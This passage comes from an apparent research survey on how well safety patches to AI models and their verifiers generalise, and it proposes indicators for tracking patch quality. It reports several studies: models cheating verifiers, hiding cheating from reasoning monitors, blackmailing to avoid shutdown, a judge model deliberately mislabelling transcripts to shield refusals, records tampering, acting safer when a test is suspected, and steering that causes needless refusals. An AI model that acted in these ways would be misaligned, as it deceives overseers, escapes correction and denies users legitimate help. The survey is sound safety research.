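In a comparable run after Google stopped the penalty from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the reasoning less open, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra cheating, because reinforcement learning can increase cheating without any such accident. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

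OpenAI had found much the same thing in a deliberate experiment in 2025. A model trained under supervision of its written reasoning learned to cheat without alerting the monitor, according to *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a post about that work. Anthropic has trained on written reasoning by accident more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that observers may see bad behaviour after such training and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. It adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on readable reasoning.

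Mistakes like these are especially harmful because they can weaken the monitoring of a model's reasoning, which is the layer of defence Gleave would keep if he could have only one.

### When the incentive goes away

The nearest unblocked strategy argument applies only when a system's training or goal still favours the result that a patch forbids. This isn't true of every patch. When a developer trains a chatbot to refuse the story of the old chemist, the chatbot usually gets no reward for explaining nerve agents some other way. The user is the one looking for another wording. Refusal patches can still be too narrow, but the cause is poor coverage or a conflict with the model's training to be helpful.

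The condition seems to hold for some models that cheat on tasks. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decision to game a task depends on its beliefs about whether anyone is overseeing it, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. A crude habit would be less sensitive to these beliefs. A patch that only makes one kind of cheating easier to detect might therefore lead such a model to cheat in another way.

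Developers can deal with the incentive directly by repairing the verifier, the program that decides whether an answer earns the reward. For example, in a test of code speed, a model can change the clock so that its code appears to take no time. A developer could forbid changing the clock, or time the code in a separate process that the model can't reach. With the separate process, changing the clock no longer earns a reward.

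Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated this kind of repair. One model looks for a way to cheat the verifier, a second patches the verifier, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks that share one verifier, the success rate of publicly known cheats fell from 62 per cent to zero. On Terminal Bench, where the tasks have their own tests, it fell only from 50 to 39 per cent. The shared verifier probably explains much of the gap, because a repair for one KernelBench task protected all the others.

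In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Zeng, Zhong and colleagues first moved each verifier into a separate workspace and copied over only the model's output. A weaker OpenAI model then made the repairs, which they tested against stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. These are the results for Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original | After separation | After repeated repair |
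|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with the verifier's code in view | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement against a model that couldn't see the verifier. When the model could see it, nearly all of the improvement came from repeated patching, and cheating still succeeded more than half the time. A model in training normally can't read the verifier, so the first result is closer to ordinary use. But both studies tested finished models that were told to cheat, and neither trained a model against the repaired verifiers. A model that gets thousands of attempts and a reward for each success might find gaps that these models missed.

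*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained models after patching a verifier, in a small experiment on which gaps matter most. The verifier wrongly accepted one string as an answer to every question, and it also accepted a different wrong string for each question. One patch blocked the shared string and another blocked all the individual ones. Both eliminated the same number of wrong passes, so an ordinary audit would have rated them equally. After training, the model was truly correct 98.7 per cent of the time with the shared string blocked, and 90.9 per cent with the individual strings blocked.

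When each training step changed the model more, the gap widened to about 38 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. A wrong answer that works on every question is rewarded every time, so training can strengthen it much faster. The verifier's own scores stayed above 97 per cent with either patch, so a developer watching only those scores would not have noticed the difference.

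## Whether repairs to a model carry over to failures nobody treated

Repairing a verifier changes what training rewards, but most safety patches train the model on examples of how it should have behaved. Critics call this whack-a-mole, arguing that fine-tuning teaches a model not to show bad behaviour in the cases its developers caught and leaves the cause in place. The usual reply is that avoidance does generalise in practice. For example, chatbots refuse most requests for poisons, even though nobody trains them on every possible request.

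Both sides can point to real cases, partly because they mean different kinds of transfer. A repair might carry over to a rewording of the reported failure, to a new test of the same fault, to the same fault when the model has tools, or to a different fault. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, repairs often carried over to rewordings and new tests of the same fault, but much less reliably to models with tools or to different faults.

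### Ten failures and an automated repair team

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that design repairs for other models. The study covered ten failures, such as deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), each in a small open-weight model chosen because it clearly had the problem. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

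Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code for cheating, such as training on test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. It was not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

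c = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a repair achieves 80 per cent on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 40 per cent. A repair that leaves any benchmark unimproved, such as an ad hoc fix that helps on only one, scores zero.

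The researchers also kept back one benchmark per failure that the agents never saw.

| Failure | Improvement on the agents' benchmarks | What the unseen benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | A model using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
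| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the other tests |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, with repeated pushback |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring repair also improved the unseen benchmark. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Repaired models did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios and tries to draw out the bad behaviour.

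These results are good evidence against the claim that fine-tuning only suppresses the cases it was trained on. But Chen and colleagues required each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the others. Their deception benchmarks all tempt or pressure a model into saying something it knows is false. They deliberately left out lying on a user's instructions, which is a different problem, so the study doesn't show that fixing one kind of lying fixes another.

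Transfer also varied a lot. In the audit, where 1 is safest and 10 is worst, the prompt injection repair lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86 per cent of the possible improvement. The deception repair lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 per cent. A developer who saw only the benchmark results, 79 and 82 per cent, would have thought the two repairs about equally good. For both failures, a middling repair did about as well in the audit as the winning one, so the agents' later gains on the benchmarks may have added little real safety.

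### Where the automated repairs fell short

Repairs transferred much less reliably when the agents had only one benchmark to work on. A team working on a single prompt injection benchmark achieved 70.9 per cent of the possible improvement on it. The same repair achieved 2.0 per cent on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9 per cent on a third, where it made the model worse. On the unseen benchmark with tools, however, it achieved 69.4 per cent. The researchers present this experiment as a failure to generalise, but the results also suggest that it is hard to predict where a narrow repair will work.

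They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, giving each of three teams a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but on the ones it hadn't seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can also score well on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. On one such benchmark, repairs that failed a check for excessive refusals achieved 80.1 per cent of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6 per cent for those that passed.

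The main repairs probably also made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any repair that clearly lowered a model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten winning repairs passed this check but still lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the check's margin of error of about 11 to 13 points. But if the repairs had no effect on this score, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 200 times, even allowing for several repairs having started from the same model.

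### Harmless questions next to a repaired jailbreak

General tests can also miss damage close to the repair. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 hand-checked cases in which one of eight open-weight models had given real help with a harmful request. The main experiment used 200 of these, 50 from each of four models.

For each harmful prompt, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same intent, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also wrote ten harmless look-alikes, five that kept the structure of the request and five that reused its dangerous words. For a prompt asking for five ways to silence a pistol with household materials, a look-alike of the first kind might ask for five ways to silence a squeaky door, and one of the second kind might ask how museums store antique pistols.

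The researchers tested four forms of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it runs but not its weights. The simplest, AST, pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. The other three are meant to do so mainly when a request looks harmful. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts resembling them that it did not refuse.

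| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

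The repairs from all four methods carried over to many of the variants, but some methods achieved this by making models refuse almost anything similar. With AST, Gemma refused more than 70 per cent of the harmless look-alikes. This damage can also be hard to detect with general tests. CAST lowered Llama's score on a broad knowledge test by only 0.07 points, while the share of look-alikes it answered fell by 26.3 points.

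PatchBench tests repairs on close variants of the original prompt, such as misspellings, which differ from it much less than a new jailbreak technique would. The four methods also strengthen refusal in general, so their success with variants is little evidence of how a patch trained on one reported prompt would perform. But harmless look-alike prompts like PatchBench's could be used to measure the share of harmless coding requests that Anthropic's new classifier blocked, which is missing from the company's account of its Fable 5 repair.

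### Small patches that interfere with each other

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to fix a released model without retraining it. The developer trains a prefix, a short run of numbers that the system places before every prompt, to make the model answer more like a safer one. The prefix is 50 tokens long and adds about 0.003 per cent to the size of a 7-billion-parameter model.

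Separate prefixes reduced toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, often to about the level of the safer model. The toxicity prefix also worked on prompts from a different source. But when the researchers tried to treat toxicity and gender bias together in Llama-2, the prefixes interfered with each other.

| Patches in use | Toxic rate | Gendered-language score (lower is better) |
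|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch | 43% | 0.70 |
| Bias patch | 0% | 0.01 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| Bias patch trained on top of a fixed toxicity patch | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on both | 58% | 0.03 |

The bias patch also seems to have eliminated toxicity, but text quality fell sharply, so Arif and colleagues did not count this as transfer. The toxicity patch did nothing for bias. Averaging the two patches removed all the protection against toxicity, and adding one after the other removed most of it. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation combines specialist patches.

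The method also needs a safer model to imitate, so it can't repair a failure that every available model shares. Patched models resisted several known adaptive attacks about as well as the safer models did, but the paper leaves open whether they would resist stronger ones.

### From chat to tools

A model can also behave well in conversation but badly when it has tools. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* gave models tasks at fictional companies and left them no harmless way to reach their goals. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study concluded that existing safety training did not reliably prevent this.

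A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem in Claude 4 to its harmlessness training, nearly all of which had consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not carry over to an agent that could read a company's email and act on it.

The researchers tested this explanation by adding descriptions of tools to some of the chat exercises and making the background instructions more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them. The model still improved somewhat faster in the staged dilemmas. This suggests that part of the earlier training had come to depend on the conversation looking like an ordinary chat, and that a developer can reduce that dependence without writing an exercise for every possible tool.

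### Reasons and examples

Kutasov and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the behaviour itself. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI declined to do so. In another version, they asked the AI to think about its values while it wrote the answers, then removed that instruction before training. The AI still declined in these answers, but it explained why more often.

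Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These were much less like the tests, because the AI had no unethical action of its own to take.

| Added training | Average rate of misbehaviour in three staged dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of declining | 15% |
| Examples that also explain the AI's values | about 3% |
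| A larger set of those explanations (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Training on the advice barely helped without this step, so using situations unlike the test was not enough on its own. The content of the answers made most of the difference. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the reasons in the answers from the effect of their quality, because the rewrite may have improved the answers in other ways.

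The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour, but not the rate in audits the researchers had held back. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

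Other work partly supports training on principles. The Anthropic team that developed training with a written constitution compared detailed principles with a single instruction to do what is good for humanity. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the single principle worked surprisingly well, but specific ones gave developers better control over particular behaviours. The model also has to infer what a general principle means from its training data, so a developer may not notice a bias until after release.

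*Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to make their stated principles match their behaviour. The match also improved for principles and types of request left out of training. But a model can improve the match by describing its bad behaviour more accurately, so this result alone doesn't show that the model became safer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) paired each training prompt with a randomly chosen set of principles, so that the model had to learn to apply whichever principles it was given. If this skill transfers well enough, a developer could change a rule without retraining the model.

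### What turned up after the blackmail repair

Anthropic has used these methods in every model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports that Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original dilemmas. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for other failures.

In one simulation, a startup founder asked an AI agent to tidy company files in ways that would hide a suspicious payment to himself. Over 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records every time and GPT-5.5 did so 13 times. Claude Opus 4.8 tampered once and Sonnet 4.6 never did, as one would expect if the newer training carried over. But Opus 4.6, which had also received that training, tampered eight times. The rates are a poor basis for ranking companies because the researchers developed the scenario partly against an earlier Claude model.

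Claude did much worse as a judge of other models. Lynch and colleagues showed it transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction, for example to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time. When they said that transcripts with the other label would be used instead, it gave the wrong label 3.3 per cent of the time. In some of its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that "non-compliant" was correct and then chose the other label to protect the refusal.

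Training a model to reason from its values might contribute to this, since the judge put one of its values ahead of an accurate answer. Lynch and colleagues did not test that explanation, but they did find a simple patch. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time. Several other Claude models often refused to give a label, which Anthropic permits. The stricter definition fixes the problem in this one grading task, and a developer would have to check separately whether the model distorts its answers in other kinds of evaluation.

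### Alignment drift

A long series of repairs could cause a problem that isn't visible in any single repair. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines the hypothesis that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough changes, even if developers select for good behaviour with a fixed set of imperfect tests.

Suppose each change to a model has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw, and developers use tests to find and remove nine in ten of these flaws. Each change then has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving a hidden flaw. After 100 changes, the chance of at least one hidden flaw is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent, and after 1,000 changes it is about 63 per cent. The model still passes every test, because the only flaws left are those the tests miss. Better tests would reduce the risk, as would later changes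 that happened to remove a hidden flaw.

Clymer and colleagues raise a strong objection to their own hypothesis. A misaligned model that passes every test is in a very specific state too, so random changes needn't lead there. The argument for drift works only if there are many more such states than aligned ones and training can move a model between them without making it worse at its work. Nobody seems to have tested either assumption directly.

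One simulation followed a population of 10,000 agents, each with its own chance of becoming misaligned at every step. When an agent's misalignment was detectable, the simulation replaced it with an aligned agent. Alignment declined only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the simulation soon removed agents that became misaligned quickly and detectably. But when few of the starting agents were slow to become misaligned, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline levelled off.

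The evidence from real models is mixed. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training, and that training a model against a lie detector makes the detector less effective. Clymer and colleagues saw little drift in one Llama model trained on ordinary instructions, while in GPT-4o mini misbehaviour rose and then fell again. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current AI agents. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but this was not a hard test because the further training also rewarded harmlessness.

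Two results from elsewhere show how individual steps towards drift could happen. Google's misapplied penalty made a model's written reasoning less useful as a test. The capability check that Chen and colleagues used can miss a fall of 10 points. They always compared a repaired model with the original, but if a developer compared each new version only with the previous one, five repairs could add up to a fall of 50 points without ever failing the check.

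### Repairs for a few dollars an hour

Repairs carried over most reliably when developers had judged them against several dissimilar tests, or when the training explained why an answer was right. Training on closely contrasting prompts may also help. The best deception repair used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. But this repair achieved only 28 per cent of the possible improvement in the audit, so training on contrasts doesn't guarantee that a repair will carry over.

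More complex repairs were not reliably better. As the agents worked, their methods grew more complex and scored higher. But among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Larger training sets did not raise scores either.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the cost of training the models. The researchers paid human experts $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, or as much as $1,200. On all seven failures the experts worked on, the agents' best method beat the experts' best, although the experts couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

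In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 training examples. After 60 hours, the repaired model had achieved 65 per cent of the possible improvement in an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on that same audit, so the result is weak evidence about whether the repairs carry over to untreated failures.

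When repairs are this easy to produce, their number mostly reflects how many the developer chose to run. The agents proposed about 1,600 methods, and a company could release just one of them or hundreds of narrow ones. SocioHack's automatic patches had already shown how quickly narrow fixes can pile up. Automated repair also depends on somebody noticing the failure and building a test for it. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a weakness of their approach, because an agent needs a benchmark to improve against.

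## How to measure whether fixes are losing ground

The cases so far suggest five measurements that would be more informative than the number of patches. These are proposals, not an established standard, and developers have published enough information to calculate only some of them.

### Five indicators

The transfer ratio measures how far a patch reaches beyond the failures that its makers used to build it:

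T = (share of later, related failures blocked) / (share of source failures blocked)

Only failures that got past the old system should count. The unrepaired models in PatchBench already refused some of the harmful prompts, so those refusals don't show that a patch worked.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring this ratio in *Rapid Response*. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques, had a language model write 1,000 similar attacks per technique, and used these to retrain a classifier that screens users' requests. On average, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the same techniques by 99.6 per cent and of altered versions by 93.6 per cent, so T was about 0.94. In one technique, for example, the attacker hides the request in a code. The classifier had learned from letter-shifting ciphers and number codes, and the altered version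 used Morse code. The researchers chose these alterations themselves, so T could be much lower against attackers who had studied the new classifier.

Peng and colleagues also tried blocking the attacks with text patterns, much like antivirus signatures. After one example of each technique, the patterns cut the success rate of those techniques more than fifteenfold. On the altered versions, however, they lost much more of their effect than the classifier did. Testing only the original techniques would have made the two fixes look more alike than they were.

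Many published results can't be converted into a transfer ratio. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), a new defence let through fewer than 5 per cent of attacks of known types and fewer than 10 per cent of novel ones. Some of those attacks would have failed without the defence, so the ratio of the two block rates would make the defence look better than it is.

The repeat rate measures how often old problems come back:

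R = (new failures in a class already patched) / (all new failures)

The result depends heavily on how broad the classes are. It can range from nearly every jailbreak being a repeat, if "role play" is one class, to none, if every wording is its own class. Somebody therefore has to define the classes in advance. Timm and colleagues offer a possible starting point. They call 23 of their 67 techniques "core strategies", which carry the harmful request. One of these shows the model a fictitious technical manual with a gap to fill in. The other 44 techniques add a persona, disguise the text or ask a follow-up question. A developer could classify each new jailbreak by its core strategy and ignore the other techniques it uses.

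Nobody seems to have published a repeat rate for an AI system. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack. This doesn't mean the repeat rate was 100 per cent, because FAR.AI built its attacks almost entirely from known techniques and so was unlikely to find any other kind, and because the AI's developer hadn't necessarily patched every class that researchers knew about.

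The third indicator is the average growth in the cost to break for each patch:

G = (C₁ / C₀)^(1/n) − 1

C₀ is the time or money an attack takes before a series of n patches, and C₁ is the time or money it takes afterward. The formula treats growth per patch as a compound rate, because an extra ten minutes matters more when an attack takes ten minutes than when it takes a week. The UK AI Security Institute has measured the expert hours needed for an attack, and FAR.AI has estimated the cost in dollars. Neither set of figures can be used to calculate growth per patch, because companies don't publish how many patches they made between measurements.

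The fourth is the number of harmless requests lost per patch:

H = (F₁ − F₀) / n

F₀ and F₁ are the shares of harmless requests that the system blocks before and after the n patches. Several developers have measured F on ordinary traffic, though seldom for one patch at a time. They should also measure it on harmless requests that resemble the repaired failure, as PatchBench does. Using such requests, Canesse and colleagues found that after one repair, a Llama model mostly refused harmless prompts built like the harmful one but seldom refused those that shared only its dangerous words. This comparison shows developers which features of a prompt trigger refusals. The study's automatic grader missed 11 refusals in 202 hand-checked answers and wrongly reported four, so such tests probably understate the losses slightly.

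The last indicator is the share of patches that developers needed because of earlier patches:

D = (patches that repair damage from earlier patches) / (all patches)

Loosening a filter that an earlier patch made too strict would count. If each patch leads to q further patches on average, D equals q, so Brooks's 20 to 50 per cent is also a rough estimate of D for software. There seems to be no published figure for AI systems. Canesse and colleagues name a central problem for future work, which is that many repairs can interfere with each other and cause growing harm to how the system handles harmless requests.

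### Two programmes with forty patches each

Suppose two developers, A and B, each go from 10 patches to 40 in a year, and both block 95 per cent of the failures their patches were based on. A's patches also block 60 per cent of later variants of those failures, while B's block 8 per cent. The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak rises from 10 minutes to 7 hours for A, and from 10 to 14 minutes for B. The share of harmless requests wrongly blocked rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent for A, and from 0.4 to 4 per cent for B.

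Illustrating the other two indicators takes a few more invented numbers. Each developer has patched 16 of 23 classes of attack. Testers try ten new attacks from every class, each aimed at a single harmful answer. All the attacks from the seven unpatched classes succeed. In the patched classes, 64 of 160 attacks get past A's defences and 147 get past B's. Of the new patches, 3 of A's 30 and 12 of B's repair damage from earlier ones.

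| Indicator | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer ratio | 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 | 0.08 / 0.95 = 0.08 |
| Repeat rate | 64 / 134 = 48% | 147 / 217 = 68% |
| Growth in cost to break per patch | 42^(1/30) − 1 = 13.3% | 1.4^(1/30) − 1 = 1.1% |
| Harmless requests lost per patch | 0.2 / 30 = 0.007 percentage points | 3.6 / 30 = 0.12 percentage points |
| Patches needed because of earlier patches | 3 / 30 = 10% | 12 / 30 = 40% |

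A's method is progressive and B's is degenerating, although both have the same number of patches and the same record against reported failures. At these rates, A's system becomes twice as hard to break about every six patches, and B's about every 62. If each developer handles a million harmless requests a day, A now blocks 6,000 of them and B blocks 40,000. Of B's 30 patches, 12 fixed problems caused by its earlier patches, so only 18 dealt with new problems.

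If the patches did nothing, 160 of the 230 attacks, or 70 per cent, would fall in patched classes. A's repeat rate of 48 per cent is well below that figure, even though it means that almost half of A's new failures belong to classes it has already patched. B's rate is barely below it. The do-nothing figure rises as a developer patches more classes, so a rising repeat rate does not by itself show that the patches are getting worse.

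These differences are large enough to show up in a small test. If the testers tried 50 later variants on each system, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 46 to 72 per cent around A's 60 per cent and roughly 3 to 19 per cent around B's 8 per cent. Detecting a difference between 60 and 50 per cent would take nearly 400 variants per system.

Real results will often be less consistent. A patch can have a high transfer ratio because it makes the model refuse almost everything, so T has to be read alongside H. The growth in the cost to break is also an average, and one change, such as a new classifier, may account for nearly all of it while the other 29 patches contribute almost nothing.

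### Why a close fit to past failures can mislead

A and B fit their past failures equally well, and a related problem arises when statisticians fit curves to data. Suppose ten measurements lie along a straight line, apart from small random errors. A line with two adjustable numbers (its height and slope) narrowly misses most of the points. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point, but it bends to follow the errors, so it will probably predict an eleventh measurement less accurately than the line.

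The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober took up this problem in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), using a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict new data:

estimated predictive accuracy = (log L − k) / N

L is the probability of the data according to the best-fitting curve in the family, k is the number of adjustable parameters, and N is the number of data points. Each parameter carries a penalty of one unit. On average, a parameter that captures nothing real improves the fit to the old data by half a unit, because it fits the errors in that data, and worsens the fit to new data by half a unit. The fit to the old data is therefore one unit too high as an estimate of the fit to new data. With the penalty, adding a parameter helps only if it makes the data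 at least e (about 2.7) times as probable.

Suppose log L is −20 for the straight line and −15 for the curve. The line scores (−20 − 2)/10 = −2.2 and the curve scores (−15 − 10)/10 = −2.5. The curve fits the old data better, but the line should predict better. Forster and Sober argue that this helps explain why scientists are right to distrust ad hoc theories. A theorist who adds a parameter for every fact that doesn't fit improves the fit each time, but often makes the theory's predictions less accurate.

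A list of forbidden phrases, with one entry for each reported jailbreak, closely resembles the ten-parameter curve. But the formula can't score safety training, and the number of patches can't stand in for k. Retraining a model changes its weights without adding any, so k stays the same. Large neural networks can also predict well with more weights than training examples, so a penalty for each weight would be far too harsh. And some patches make a system simpler, as Anthropic's exchange classifier did by handling two groups of attacks at once.

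The formula also assumes that new data will come from the same source as the old. Attackers break this assumption by deliberately looking for whatever the patches missed, so even a defence that passed Akaike's test might do worse than predicted. Only the general warning applies to patches: a patch's success on the failures used to build it overstates how well it will do on others.

A jailbreak from last year can fairly test a new patch if the developers kept it out of their work on the patch. *State of the field*, a review of philosophers' work on prediction, reports that most philosophers now count evidence as novel if scientists didn't consider it when they built the theory, even if it was already available. Most also accept that fitting known evidence provides some support for a theory, whereas Lakatos held that only novel predictions do. So if a patch blocks 95 per cent of the failures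 that developers used to make it, that is some evidence that it works.

### What can distort the indicators

Better attackers can make good patches look worse. They find a universal jailbreak sooner, which lowers the time to break the system, and they write cleverer variants, which lowers the transfer ratio. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of those an expert designed, a twelvefold difference with no change to the model. A new team of testers should therefore attack the old version of the system as well. If it breaks the old version in 5 minutes and the previous team needed 10, it should roughly double its times on the new version before comparing them with the previous team's.

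Having more attackers, without more skill among them, mostly raises the number of reports. This matters less because the indicators are ratios, but it can still shorten the time until somebody succeeds. If evaluators measure the effort a jailbreak takes by the time from release to the first success, a system that attracts a thousand attackers will look weaker than an equally strong one that attracts ten. Counting the total hours all attackers spent avoids this problem.

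Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting failures, also change which failures get reported. If a company pays only for the first report of each technique, people have little reason to send in variants, and the repeat rate will be too low. If it pays extra for beating the latest patch, the rate will be too high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe way to report jailbreaks, so many failures presumably never reach a company's records. A better reporting channel could bring in a backlog of old failures and sharply raise the repeat rate even as the company became more careful.

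Wider use can bias indicators in both directions. When a company starts selling a chatbot to programmers, the chatbot receives many more harmless requests that look like hacking. False positives rise even if nobody changes the filter, and H attributes the increase to whatever patches came out that month. New users also bring new languages and tasks, which lead to new classes of failure and lower the repeat rate without improving any old patch. A developer can separate these effects by testing each version on a fixed sample of harmless requests as well as on current traffic.

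The same safeguards can be easier to break on a stronger model, which may, for example, understand a code that its monitor can't read. They can also be harder to break, because a stronger model may reason more carefully about harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no overall relationship between ability and robustness, so no standard adjustment can correct for this. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper published by FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety tests from both before and after they add their safeguards. Testing the same model with and without a patch would provide this comparison for a single patch, but if the patch was made by retraining, the company needs to have kept a copy of the earlier weights.

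Tests that stay the same become less useful as developers learn what is in them. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, applies publicly known attacks and measures how much worse a system performs with them than without them. This is a reasonable way to compare systems on the day of the test, but companies patch their systems against widely shared prompts, so an old list makes both the transfer ratio and the cost to break look too high.

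The security company Gray Swan tries to avoid this in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by keeping the test items private. It runs the same tests on dozens of models and takes its attacks from public competitions. It reports that a single attempt has a 1.4 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Private items still become outdated, because attackers move on to techniques that weren't in the competitions.

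A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models did best. These scores measure whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about it during a test or act on it.

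*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, provides some evidence about how models behave when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the rest. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the more obvious tests may also have been easier. In one episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and went ahead with the unsafe action.

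If suspicion did cause the difference, a patch could appear to work just by making the model more suspicious. Suppose a model suspects a test in 6 per cent of episodes before a patch and in 50 per cent afterwards, and the patch changes nothing else. The measured rate of unsafe behaviour would fall from about 38 per cent to 31.5 per cent, with no improvement in real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises this possibility about OpenAI's training against scheming, which reduced hidden misbehaviour while making models more aware of their situation.

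This bias makes the transfer ratio too high and the repeat rate too low. It matters most for failures in the model's own behaviour, such as deception or cheating, and less for jailbreaks that a separate classifier blocks, because a classifier that scores each message the same way doesn't behave differently during tests. Testers can check for the bias by measuring how often the model recognises that it is being tested before and after each patch.
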